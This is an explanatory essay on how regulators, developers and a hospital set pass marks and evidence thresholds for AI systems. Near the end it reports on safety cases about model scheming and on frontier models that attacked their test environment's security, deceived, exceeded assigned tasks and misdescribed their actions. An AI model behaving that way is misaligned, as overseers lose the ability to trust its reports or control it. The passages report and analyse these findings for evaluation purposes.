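Under the current text of the EU AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must test high-risk AI systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act does not name a metric or define a probabilistic threshold. A natural reading is a pass mark with a stated confidence, such as "at least 90% detection, with 95% confidence". Providers must also reduce the residual risk to a level judged acceptable, but the Act gives no number for that level either.

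NIST's framework allows a vendor to set its requirement after seeing the score, and this rule would prevent that. A vendor could still choose an easy threshold at the start, but it would have to defend that choice to a regulator.

The rule has changed little because it does not yet apply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law, the requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The later date would probably apply to the X-ray system because it is a medical device. A product already on sale by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

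*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) attributes the extra burden on companies partly to delays in preparing technical standards, according to its recitals. Providers therefore have little official guidance on which threshold is "appropriate", and a vendor that wants to prepare early has to derive one itself.

### An indicative death rate for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the terms for approving fully automated vehicles. In a footnote, the Commission gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria and may use another metric if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The Commission did not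 change this footnote when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's research centre, calls the footnote "merely one example" of how to use accident data. It adds that the figure does not reflect the performance of careful, competent drivers, which manufacturers have to consider where data exist. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the draft regulation for a related reason. It wanted manufacturers to use recent data from the same area and type of service, and to aim for more safety than those data show. For valet parking, for example, it said that a criterion based on decades-old national figures for other kinds of vehicle could make roads less safe.

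This limit is also very hard to test. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet it. A fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night would take 34 years. The EU caps registrations of each type of driverless vehicle at 1,500 a year, and even that many vehicles running nonstop would take more than two years. In 2026 the EU began to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking.

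Ciuffo and colleagues therefore describe other ways to estimate the risk. A manufacturer can simulate many versions of each traffic situation and weight the results by how often the situation occurs. It can replay recorded trips with the new software in control and count the collisions that would have happened. It can also split a rare accident into component failures that must coincide, measure how often each one happens on real roads, and multiply the rates. All of these methods need far less driving than a direct test, but each adds an assumption. Simulation results are accurate only if the situations are described accurately. Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and the failures of separately written programs were not independent.

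The Commission was much firmer about particular situations. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed by at least 20 km/h before any impact. For automated valet parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) goes further by requiring the approval authority, not the manufacturer, to set the pass and fail criteria.

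An authority can check a requirement about one pedestrian on a test track, so it can set a firm numerical threshold for that requirement. The overall death rate is closer to what the public cares about, but no authority could check it before a vehicle goes on sale. That rate has been useful mainly as a starting point for argument between manufacturers and authorities.

### Fixed question counts in China

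China's standard for generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), shows how many specific numbers the drafters set.

| Test | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum number sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, with people checking | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Safe answers, with software checking | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
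| Refusing questions that the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Answering questions that the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is safe if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include inciting subversion of the state, age discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The main text of the standard requires the 90%, while the question counts and refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods. Providers are to update their question banks at least once a month.

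The pair of refusal tests is well designed because a provider cannot pass both with a model that refuses everything. The minimum sample is also large enough to be informative. A model that gives 900 safe answers out of 1,000 has a 95% interval of about 88% to 92%. But the drafters compare the score, rather than the lower end of the interval, with the pass mark, so a model whose true rate is exactly 90% passes about half the time.

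The 90% pass mark is less convincing as a limit on harm. It applies to all 31 risks combined, and a bank of 2,000 questions may contain as few as 50 on each serious risk. In that case, a model could fail all 150 questions on three serious risks, including incitement to terrorism, and still score 92.5% if it got everything else right. Separate pass marks for the gravest risks would prevent this.

Providers write their own questions, which makes the test easy to game. The standard also recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If a provider used the same questions for both purposes, contamination would inflate its score. CSET's translators also doubt that anyone can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

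The document shows that a government can set a minimum amount of evidence. It specifies a sample size and a pass rate that a company, a laboratory and a regulator can all apply. It is harder to tell how much safety the 90% pass rate provides. Providers write the questions to provoke bad answers, so the failure rate is probably lower in ordinary use than in the test, but nobody can infer the rate in ordinary use from the test score.

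### Capability thresholds for frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models use a different kind of threshold, called a capability threshold, which marks the point at which a model could do enough damage to need stronger safeguards. A developer that wants to release a model under its existing safeguards therefore has to show that the model is below the threshold.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits the developers that sign it to setting such thresholds. They must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also allow a safety margin and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code sets no numbers, so its effect depends almost entirely on the criteria each company writes.

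The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known weapon. OpenAI requires safeguards against severe harm before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one. It starts with automated tests and sets a score for each that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. If a model exceeds that score, an internal safety group can treat the threshold as crossed or ask for a deeper study, such as a trial with human experts.

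Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. One of them covers models that help attackers enough to add severe expected harm from cyberattacks. The company runs "early warning" tests with an alert threshold that is easier to reach than the critical level. The gap should be large enough that a model below the alert threshold cannot reach the critical level before the next round of tests. A score below the alert threshold is then evidence that the model is below the critical level now and will stay below it until the next round, if the company has predicted the pace of progress correctly.

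Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the most demanding standard of evidence. They required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was well below a threshold, or else apply the next level of safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic could not make that case for Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon did about 2.5 times as well as those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

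Both companies put the burden of proof on the developer, as the ACLU would. This works as long as the extra safeguards are manageable. It becomes difficult when the next level would mean not releasing the model at all, which is also when an outsider would most want to see the evidence.

With version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic began to rely more on regular risk reports, in which it considers a model's capabilities, the likely threats and the safeguards together and argues for an overall level of risk. This suits models that have become too capable for the simple tests, because once a model passes every exam about viruses, those exams can no longer show that it lacks dangerous knowledge. But outsiders will find it harder to say that a company has broken a promise to weigh all these factors together.

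All three frameworks describe the threshold in words, so somebody has to judge which test score corresponds to it. A score below that mark has the same weaknesses as any other clean result. The companies also revise these frameworks often, so anyone judging a release should check which version applied at the time of the release.

### Naming and weighing the errors

None of these rules sets a pass mark for the hospital's X-ray system, but the hospital can derive one. It needs to name the errors the system can make, decide how bad each one is, use those judgments to set a pass mark, choose how sure it wants to be that the system meets it, and write all of this down before the test.

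The consequences of an error depend on how the hospital uses the system. Suppose the hospital wants it to sort the queue, so that doctors read flagged images first. The baseline for judging each outcome is today's practice. When the system correctly flags a collapsed lung, the patient gets treatment sooner. When it misses one, the image goes to the back of the queue and the patient waits longer. When it flags a healthy chest, that image moves ahead of others, and those patients wait a little longer.

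To weigh a miss, the hospital can ask its doctors how many patients, h, would have to get treatment sooner to make up for one who waits because of a miss. A doctor who says nine thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a correct flag is good. The hospital should also ask people who might be patients, since they bear the consequences. The doctors will disagree, and it is useful to know about the disagreement before the test, because afterwards people tend to give whatever answer supports the product they want.

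### From weights to a pass mark

Doctors call the share of collapsed lungs that a system flags its sensitivity, s. For each collapsed lung, the hospital gains one unit of benefit with probability s and loses h units with probability 1 − s. The system does more good than harm if

s − (1 − s)h ≥ 0

which means that

s ≥ h / (1 + h)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a correct flag is good, the pass mark is 9/10, or 90%. If it is 19 times as bad, the pass mark is 19/20, or 95%. The table shows the balance for the hospital's 200 collapsed lungs a year, counting the benefit of one correct flag as 1.

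| Sensitivity | Correct flags | Misses | Balance if h = 9 | Balance if h = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 91% | 182 | 18 | +20 | −160 |
| 95% | 190 | 10 | +100 | 0 |
| 97% | 194 | 6 | +140 | +80 |

The vendor's system scored 95%, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 91.0%. Even the low end of that interval is above the pass mark for a hospital with h = 9, so the file is sufficient for that hospital as far as missed cases go. The same file is not sufficient for a hospital with h = 19, so the two hospitals can correctly reach different conclusions about the same product.

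The formula can also show what value judgement an existing limit implies. The hospital's limit of ten misses in 200 cases is a pass mark of 95%, so whoever chose it treated a miss as 19 times as bad as a correct flag is good, perhaps without realising it. If the doctors' own answers are mostly around nine, the limit is stricter than they think it should be, and the hospital ought to resolve that difference before it rejects a product.

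A lower limit s likewise gives the largest h that the evidence supports, which is s / (1 − s). This is about ten for a limit of 91.0%, but only 1.8 for the portable scanners, where the interval starts at about 64%. The hospital could therefore justify using the system on portable images only if a miss were at most 1.8 times as bad as a correct flag is good, and few doctors would rate a miss that low.

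The fraction h / (1 + h) has the same form as the earlier one for how confident the hospital must be before it installs a system, but here it gives a detection rate. Its weights compare a missed patient with a flagged one, while the earlier weights compared buying a bad product with turning away a good one. A hospital needs both numbers, and they can differ.

### Adding false alarms

The formula ignores false alarms, and these can change the answer. Let c be the harm that all false alarms do in a year, divided by the number of collapsed lungs. The pass mark then becomes

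s ≥ (h + c) / (1 + h)

Suppose that 20 false alarms do as much harm as one correct flag does good. If the system flags 5% of the 19,800 X-rays without a collapsed lung each year, it raises 990 false alarms. These cancel out the benefit of about 50 correct flags, so c is about 0.25. With h = 9, the pass mark rises from 90% to about 92.5%, so the vendor's lower limit of 91.0% is no longer enough.

The decision depends heavily on the false-alarm count that the vendor left out. At a sensitivity of 91%, the balance is only 20 units a year, enough to offset 400 false alarms. That is about 2% of the X-rays without a collapsed lung, or 36 of the 1,800 in the vendor's test set. If the missing count were 100, the vendor's file would be insufficient even for the more lenient hospital.

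### Choosing the confidence

If the hospital cared only about the average outcome, it could compare the pass mark with its best estimate, since h already accounts for the harm of a miss. Comparing the pass mark with the low end of a 95% interval adds a second layer of caution, which the hospital should justify.

The hospital has good reasons to require a high level of confidence in this case. It might sign a contract for several years, so a bad purchase would be slow to undo, while a good product that it turns down this year will still be on sale next year. The interval also doesn't account for differences between hospitals, so some extra margin is sensible. A lower level of confidence would be enough for a trial that the hospital could stop at any time.

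The choice of confidence level can decide the result. With false alarms included, the pass mark is about 92.5%. The vendor's 190 flags out of 200 give a 95% interval with a low end of 91.0%, which fails, and an 80% interval with a low end of 92.6%, which just passes. A manager who picked the confidence level after seeing the result could therefore justify either a pass or a fail with correct statistics.

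The hospital should therefore write down its rule before the test. Two sentences might be enough: "We will let the system sort the queue if, in one test on 200 patients from our archive, the low end of the 95% interval for sensitivity is at least 92.5% and the system flags no more than 5% of the other images. If it fails, we will not test it again on the same patients." Someone with authority over the purchase should sign and date the rule.

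Before running the test, the hospital should also check that a good product could pass. With only 200 cases, a system would have to flag about 193 of them to put the low end of the interval above 92.5%. Even a system with a true sensitivity of 97% would do so only about three times in four. If rejecting a good product would be a serious loss, the hospital needs a test with more cases.

### What this model leaves out

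The calculation treats every miss as equally bad. The hospital could instead give large and small collapses different weights, or set a separate pass mark for large ones. The calculation also uses one sensitivity for all patients, so the benefit to most of them could hide harm to those too ill to leave their beds.

A positive balance also does not show that the system is a better use of the money than another product or a second radiologist at night. The baseline can change too. If the hospital hired that radiologist, the queue would be short, so a correct flag would save little time and a miss would do little harm.

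The formula assumes that a flag leads to faster treatment. If doctors start to ignore the alerts, the benefit of a correct flag shrinks while the harm of a miss may not, so h rises even though the software hasn't changed.

Adding up benefits and harms is open to dispute. It works tolerably well for minutes of delay among patients who all face similar risks. But if a benefits agency's software wrongly cuts off one family's income while speeding up payments to 20 others, the family can reasonably object that nobody may trade its rights for other people's convenience. The method is also impractical for catastrophes. If h were a million, the pass mark would be 99.9999%, and no feasible number of trials could show that a system meets it.

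### Matching the evidence to the system's role

The value of h depends on how much people rely on the system. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 sets out a procedure based on a similar idea for AI models that companies use to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The guidance does not cover X-ray software, which the FDA regulates as a device, but the same reasoning applies.

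The procedure has seven steps. A company states the question it wants to answer and defines the model's role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use. It then assesses the risk, plans how to establish that the model's output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

Risk in this framework combines model influence, which is how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA expects more rigorous tests and more detailed documentation as this combined risk rises.

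In one of the FDA's examples, a model decides which trial participants are at low enough risk to go home after a dose of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The model's output is the only basis for the decision, and a mistake could kill someone, so both influence and consequence are high. In another example, a model checks whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the manufacturer independently measures a sample of vials before releasing a batch, so the model has less influence and the company needs less evidence about it.

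The FDA does not set fixed pass marks, and it encourages companies to discuss their plans with it early. If the evidence is too weak, a company can add other evidence to rely less on the model, test the model more rigorously, add controls that limit the harm, change the modelling approach, or abandon that use of the model. Only some of these options require a better model.

The consequence of an untreated collapse is always serious, but the X-ray system's influence varies widely. The weights in this table are invented and leave out false alarms.

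| Use of the system | Influence | Weight of a miss (h) | Pass mark | Is a lower limit of 91.0% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors read every image in the usual order and then see the flag | Low | About 0 | None | Yes |
| Doctors read flagged images first | Medium | 9 | 90% | Yes |
| Doctors read only flagged images | High | 99 | 99% | No |

In the first use, a miss leaves the patient no worse off than today, as long as doctors read the images as carefully as before. That condition is the hardest to guarantee, because people who expect a second opinion may look less closely. When doctors read only flagged images, a missed collapse may go unnoticed until the patient deteriorates, so almost no misses are acceptable. To show a sensitivity of 99% with 95% confidence, the vendor's system would have to detect about 300 collapsed lungs without a miss, and it has already missed ten out of 200.

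If false alarms are too frequent for the product to sort the queue, the hospital can wait for a better one. It can also start with the low-influence use, for which the vendor's file is already enough, and collect its own cases while doctors continue to read every image.

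## Making the decision, recording it and keeping the evidence current

Suppose the hospital runs its final test on 200 archive patients with a collapsed lung, and the results match the vendor's. The system flags 190 of the 200 (95%), including 17 of the 20 from portable scanners. It also flags 5% of the images that show no collapsed lung. The low end of the confidence interval for the detection rate is 91.0%. The hospital's written rule requires it to be at least 92.5%, so the system cannot be used to sort the queue. The hospital still has to decide whether to use the system in some other way, test it further or give it up.

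### Joining the results into one argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the argument is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

The writer of a case states a top claim, splits it into sub-claims, gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence supports it. The explanation is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that gives evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports that claim. In the X-ray case, a result of 190 out of 200 supports a claim about next year's patients only if they resemble the patients in the archive.

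The hospital's top claim could be that, for the next 12 months, letting version 4.1 sort its chest X-ray queue will do patients more good than harm. This claim would need at least six sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence so far | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags at least 92.5% of collapsed lungs | 190 of 200 in the archive test | The true rate may be as low as 91.0% |
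| It flags at most 5% of other images | 5% in the archive test | The true rate may be slightly higher |
| The archive's answers are correct | Two radiologists' readings, and later scans of some patients | Both radiologists overlooked the same small collapses |
| The installed product works like the tested one | None | The hospital's software fails to forward some images |
| Doctors read flagged images sooner | None | Staff stop noticing the alerts |
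| Conditions stay similar for 12 months | Two years of stable patient numbers | A new intensive care unit changes the mix |

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter way of writing such cases, calls these doubts "defeaters". The case's author can answer a defeater by showing that it is unfounded, or by changing the system or the case. With only 20 portable images, the hospital cannot show that the system works well enough on them, but it can keep the flags off those images and narrow the top claim to match. It has no such answer to the doubt in the first row, so the case for sorting the queue fails for now. Two other rows have no evidence, which someone who read only the archive test might have missed.

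### How much confidence a case can carry

All six sub-claims have to be true for the top claim to hold, so the doubts add up. If the hospital were 95% sure of each sub-claim and they were independent, it would be 74% sure of the top claim (0.95⁶). Without assuming independence, it can add the six 5% doubts and conclude that it is at least 70% sure. To be 90% sure of the top claim, it would need to be about 98.3% sure of each sub-claim.

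In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to part of a safety case about whether an AI system could help with cyberattacks. To have 95% confidence in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, and a complete case has many more. They doubt that anyone can reach such levels of confidence in judgements about future events.

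Separate lines of evidence for the same claim can help. If two studies each have a 10% chance of misleading the hospital, and their errors are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both will. But the studies may share a flaw, as separately written programs can. The hospital could also make a weaker claim, since it can be surer that the system catches at least 90% of collapsed lungs than that it catches at least 92.5%.

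The percentages are hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues tried to make them less subjective by having 50 copies of a small language model play different experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. The copies rated seven of eight doubts about the cyberattack case as 62% to 73% likely to hold. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model can easily agree on a wrong answer. The researchers found numerical confidence difficult to establish and thought the attempt mainly improved the case. The hospital should likewise use the arithmetic to find its weakest row, and be wary of giving its board a figure like 74%.

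### Authors who argue towards approval

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, among the criticisms it collects from earlier research. Barrett and colleagues write that this bias could lead a developer to test for a dangerous ability with tasks that are unlikely to reveal it.

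Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also object that many AI safety cases treat a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong just before release. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and firing birds at them is only one of many checks.

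The usual remedy is to appoint people to argue against the case. Barrett and colleagues compare the author of a case to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm as long as there is a prosecutor. They recommend that the team first attack its own argument, then hand it to colleagues who did not work on it, and finally to outsiders. One outside review found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. An opponent can also write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. The hospital could give a sceptical radiologist two days to argue that sorting the queue will harm patients. The radiologist would probably start with the very ill patients whose portable images the system would send to the back of the queue.

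Reviewing a safety case for a frontier model takes much longer. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a case Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it was as stealthy as the best humans and understood its own situation well enough. It said tests showed that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

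The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on release. The company had not defined "severe harm" in the case, or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers had little contact with the company, so it may have answers it did not publish.

The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code. The Knight Capital case is weaker because the reviewers' definition of severe harm starts at $1 billion in losses. Both cases were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could succeed without stealth. But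 the company's argument relied on the assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike case is good evidence against that.

### Four possible decisions

The hospital can approve the system for its intended use, approve it with limits, ask for more tests, or refuse it. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes that an organisation should take an action only if its confidence that the evidence justifies the action exceeds a threshold it set beforehand. Otherwise it should gather more evidence, postpone the decision or add controls. The paper does not prescribe a way to calculate this confidence, so the rule helps an organisation order its thinking but does not determine the decision.

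Two organisations may have to make different decisions about an AI system even if it gets the same test score at both. In Srivastava and Sah's example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic system, and both measure 94% accuracy. The first introduced it in a randomised order that allows a comparison with earlier care, and recorded every case in which a doctor overruled it. The second let doctors use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can defend keeping the system, while the second cannot tell whether patients are better off with it.

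Approval with limits works when the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one proposed. The archive test is enough for the low-influence use, in which doctors read every image in the usual order and then see the flag. The hospital can hide the flags on portable images. It should do this in the software, since on a busy night doctors would probably not follow a memo to ignore them.

Refusal makes sense when no affordable test could justify approval, or when a better product is available. If the archive test had found a detection rate of 80%, the interval would have run from about 74% to 85%, and the hospital could have refused the system without further testing. At 95%, it makes more sense to approve the limited use and ask for more tests before the system sorts the queue.

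### When more testing is worth its cost

Another test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. Even then, the result may come too late.

The hospital can estimate this with the weights it used for its pass mark, which count the benefit of a correct flag as one unit and the harm of a miss as nine. With about 990 false alarms a year, sorting the queue gains about 50 units a year if the true detection rate is 95% and loses about 30 if it is 91%. Suppose the hospital puts the chances of these two rates at 60% and 40%, and would use the product for at most the next five years.

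| Choice | Expected balance over five years |
|---|---|
| Start sorting the queue now | 5 × (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 30) = 90 |
| Learn the true rate in six months, then start only if it is 95% | 4.5 × 0.6 × 50 = 135 |
| Learn the true rate in 2.15 years, then start only if it is 95% | 2.85 × 0.6 × 50 = about 86 |

A quick answer would be worth up to 45 units, while a slow one would leave the hospital worse off on average than starting now. Real tests are worth less because they cost money and leave some doubt.

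The table also shows that the hospital's rule forbids starting now even though doing so has a positive expected balance. The hospital accepted this drawback because a bad contract is slow to undo, and an unwelcome result is a poor reason to abandon the rule. The expected benefit of starting is, however, a good reason to get the missing evidence quickly.

If the system scores 95% again, the hospital needs about 430 new cases of collapsed lung to raise the low end of the interval to 92.5%. At 200 cases a year, that takes the 2.15 years shown in the table. Even then, a system with a true rate of 95% would have only about a 50% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, the hospital would need about 780 cases, which would take almost four years to collect.

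### Pooling cases or hiding the flags

Other hospitals could supply cases much faster. Four partners of the same size, each with a two-year archive, would together have about 1,600 cases of collapsed lung. Each could run the same version of the system on its own computers and share only the counts, so no patient's images would have to leave the hospital. The partners would need to agree on a definition of collapsed lung and use the same flag setting.

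How much the pooled cases are worth depends on how alike the hospitals are. Let p be the average detection rate and d the typical difference (the standard deviation) between one hospital's true rate and the average. In a simple statistical model, even an unlimited number of cases from elsewhere tells the hospital only as much as this many of its own:

p(1 − p) / d²

If p is 95% and d is one percentage point, the answer is 475 cases, which would be enough. If d is two points, it is only about 119. The hospital should therefore ask for each partner's results separately, although results from only four partners will give a rough estimate of d.

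The alternative is a silent trial, in which the installed system runs on current patients but staff do not see its flags. The system then cannot influence the doctors' readings, so the hospital can compare those readings with the flags fairly. Somebody should still check the flagged images after the doctors have read them, in case the system found a collapse that a doctor missed.

A silent trial gathers cases of collapsed lung only as fast as patients arrive with them, so three months would bring only about 50. But the system would also process about 4,950 other images, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about 0.6 percentage points. If the hospital's software failed to forward 2% of images, about 100 would be missing from the log. Doctors do not see the system's flags during the trial, so it cannot measure how they respond to them.

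Pooling and a silent trial provide evidence for different rows of the assurance case, so the hospital should do both if it can. It could run the system silently for three months while the partners count their cases, then switch on the flags for the limited use and measure how the doctors respond.

### What the written decision must contain

The record should start with the decision and state exactly what staff may do. For example, it might say, "From 1 June 2027, doctors may see version 4.1's flags after reading each image from a fixed scanner. The system may not change the order of the queue." The record should then give the rule that the hospital set before the test, the result, and the fact that the system failed the rule for sorting the queue. Otherwise, a new manager might find the 95% a year later and assume that it was a pass.

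The record also needs the assurance case, including doubts the hospital rejected and objections from people who disagreed with the decision. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives the level of confidence visually where possible, because many have little technical background. A one-page diagram with the weak sub-claims marked in red might be enough.

Residual risk should appear as an expected number of events. On fixed scanners, the system missed 7 of 180 collapsed lungs in the archive test, so the hospital can expect about seven misses a year on those scanners if its mix of patients stays the same. Doctors will still read the images the system misses, in the usual order.

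Some risks have no numerical estimate. The hospital does not know whether doctors will read less carefully once they expect a flag. The record should say so and name who will look for signs of it, because readers could later mistake an omission for a finding of no risk.

Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In safety engineering, as Feakins and colleagues explain, a named "risk owner" either accepts it or spends more on reducing it. Under the British regulatory standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The hospital's risk owner might be its medical director, who should sign the record and set an expiry date for the approval.

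### Release decisions in 2026

OpenAI made two opposite decisions about similar models in September 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained why the company planned to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never tried.

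OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release, but did not explain what refusal rate would have been too low. Other filters and monitoring back up the model's refusals, so the 8.5% it failed to refuse need not lead to harm. OpenAI's result of zero is harder to rely on, because it did not carry over to every similar situation. In AISI's hacking exercises, the same model tried to attack an outsider in 32% of runs, although it usually recognised that the results from its tools were fabricated.

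On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed this to high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) adds that the model could fail to describe its actions accurately.

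*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better at working without human help. Its faults are particularly serious in that kind of work, because the user does not watch each step and has to rely on the model's report. The cancellation is also better evidence of restraint than dropping a product that worked badly would be, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a more capable model.

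Still, an outsider cannot tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or how far below it the model fell. This became more important in November, when OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next release, with a section on one form of deception. A reader would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the pass mark for each, to judge how much had improved.

OpenAI does want to document more of this. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The paper treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Such documentation would also cover whether the company's own staff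 may use the model, which a refusal to release it leaves open. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and monitoring.

The US government's decisions in June are harder to assess. Forlini mentions no test result behind the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or behind the models' return to the market after work on security. Their return implies that something had improved enough, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was protection against theft, safeguards against misuse or something else. So they cannot use the decision to predict how the government will treat the next model.

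In November, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The pause is more useful than an open-ended delay because it has a condition for ending. To check whether the company has met that condition, an outsider would need to know which test the filters must pass and with what score.

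### Why evidence expires

Even a well-documented approval rests on past results. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says a safety case should specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. This matters especially for frontier models, because developers are working to increase some of the abilities that a safety case may assume are absent.

The X-ray system's evidence can go out of date even if the product doesn't change. This can happen through "drift", a change in the data or in its relation to the right answers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes three types. The inputs can change, as when more images come from portable scanners. The share of positive cases can change, as when the hospital opens a trauma centre. Or the right answer for the same input can change, as when radiologists, following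 new medical guidelines, count very small collapses that they used to ignore.

The hospital could notice the first two by counting images and diagnoses, but it cannot detect the third from the images alone, because they look the same as before. In Solozobov's experiment on about 590,000 card transactions, a combination of warning signals detected every simulated change that affected the inputs, but missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. A system can therefore become much worse while its monitoring screen shows no drift.

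Finding such a change requires correct answers, which often arrive late. A bank may learn weeks after a payment that it was fraudulent. Solozobov calls this wait a "blind period" and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. The study's score for evidence strength fell as the wait grew, even without drift, and fell fastest when the correct answers changed. The study used one dataset with artificial changes and did not establish the score at which an organisation should act.

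The blind period is short in the hospital's limited use because doctors read every image. It would be much longer if they read only flagged images. Giving a system more influence can therefore weaken its monitoring data, even though the system then needs stronger evidence.

### What should trigger a new test

Monitoring, like testing, has few cases to work with. The hospital sees about 50 collapsed lungs every three months. Suppose it retests the system whenever it misses six or more of them in a quarter. If the true detection rate is still 95%, chance alone will trigger a retest in about 4% of quarters. If the rate has dropped to 85%, the rule has a 78% chance of triggering a retest in the first quarter. For a drop to 91%, the chance is about 29% a quarter, so the hospital would often need most of a year to notice a decline large enough to make sorting the queue harmful.

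The hospital therefore needs triggers that do not depend on counting misses. NIST's report AI 800-4 is devoted to monitoring deployed systems, but the hospital has to choose triggers that fit its product.

| Trigger | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Detection and false-alarm rates | The archive test, on the old and new versions |
| The hospital changes its imaging software | That every image reaches the model | A run of known images through the installed system |
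| New staff or departments start using the system | How doctors respond to the flags | A short pilot with the new users |
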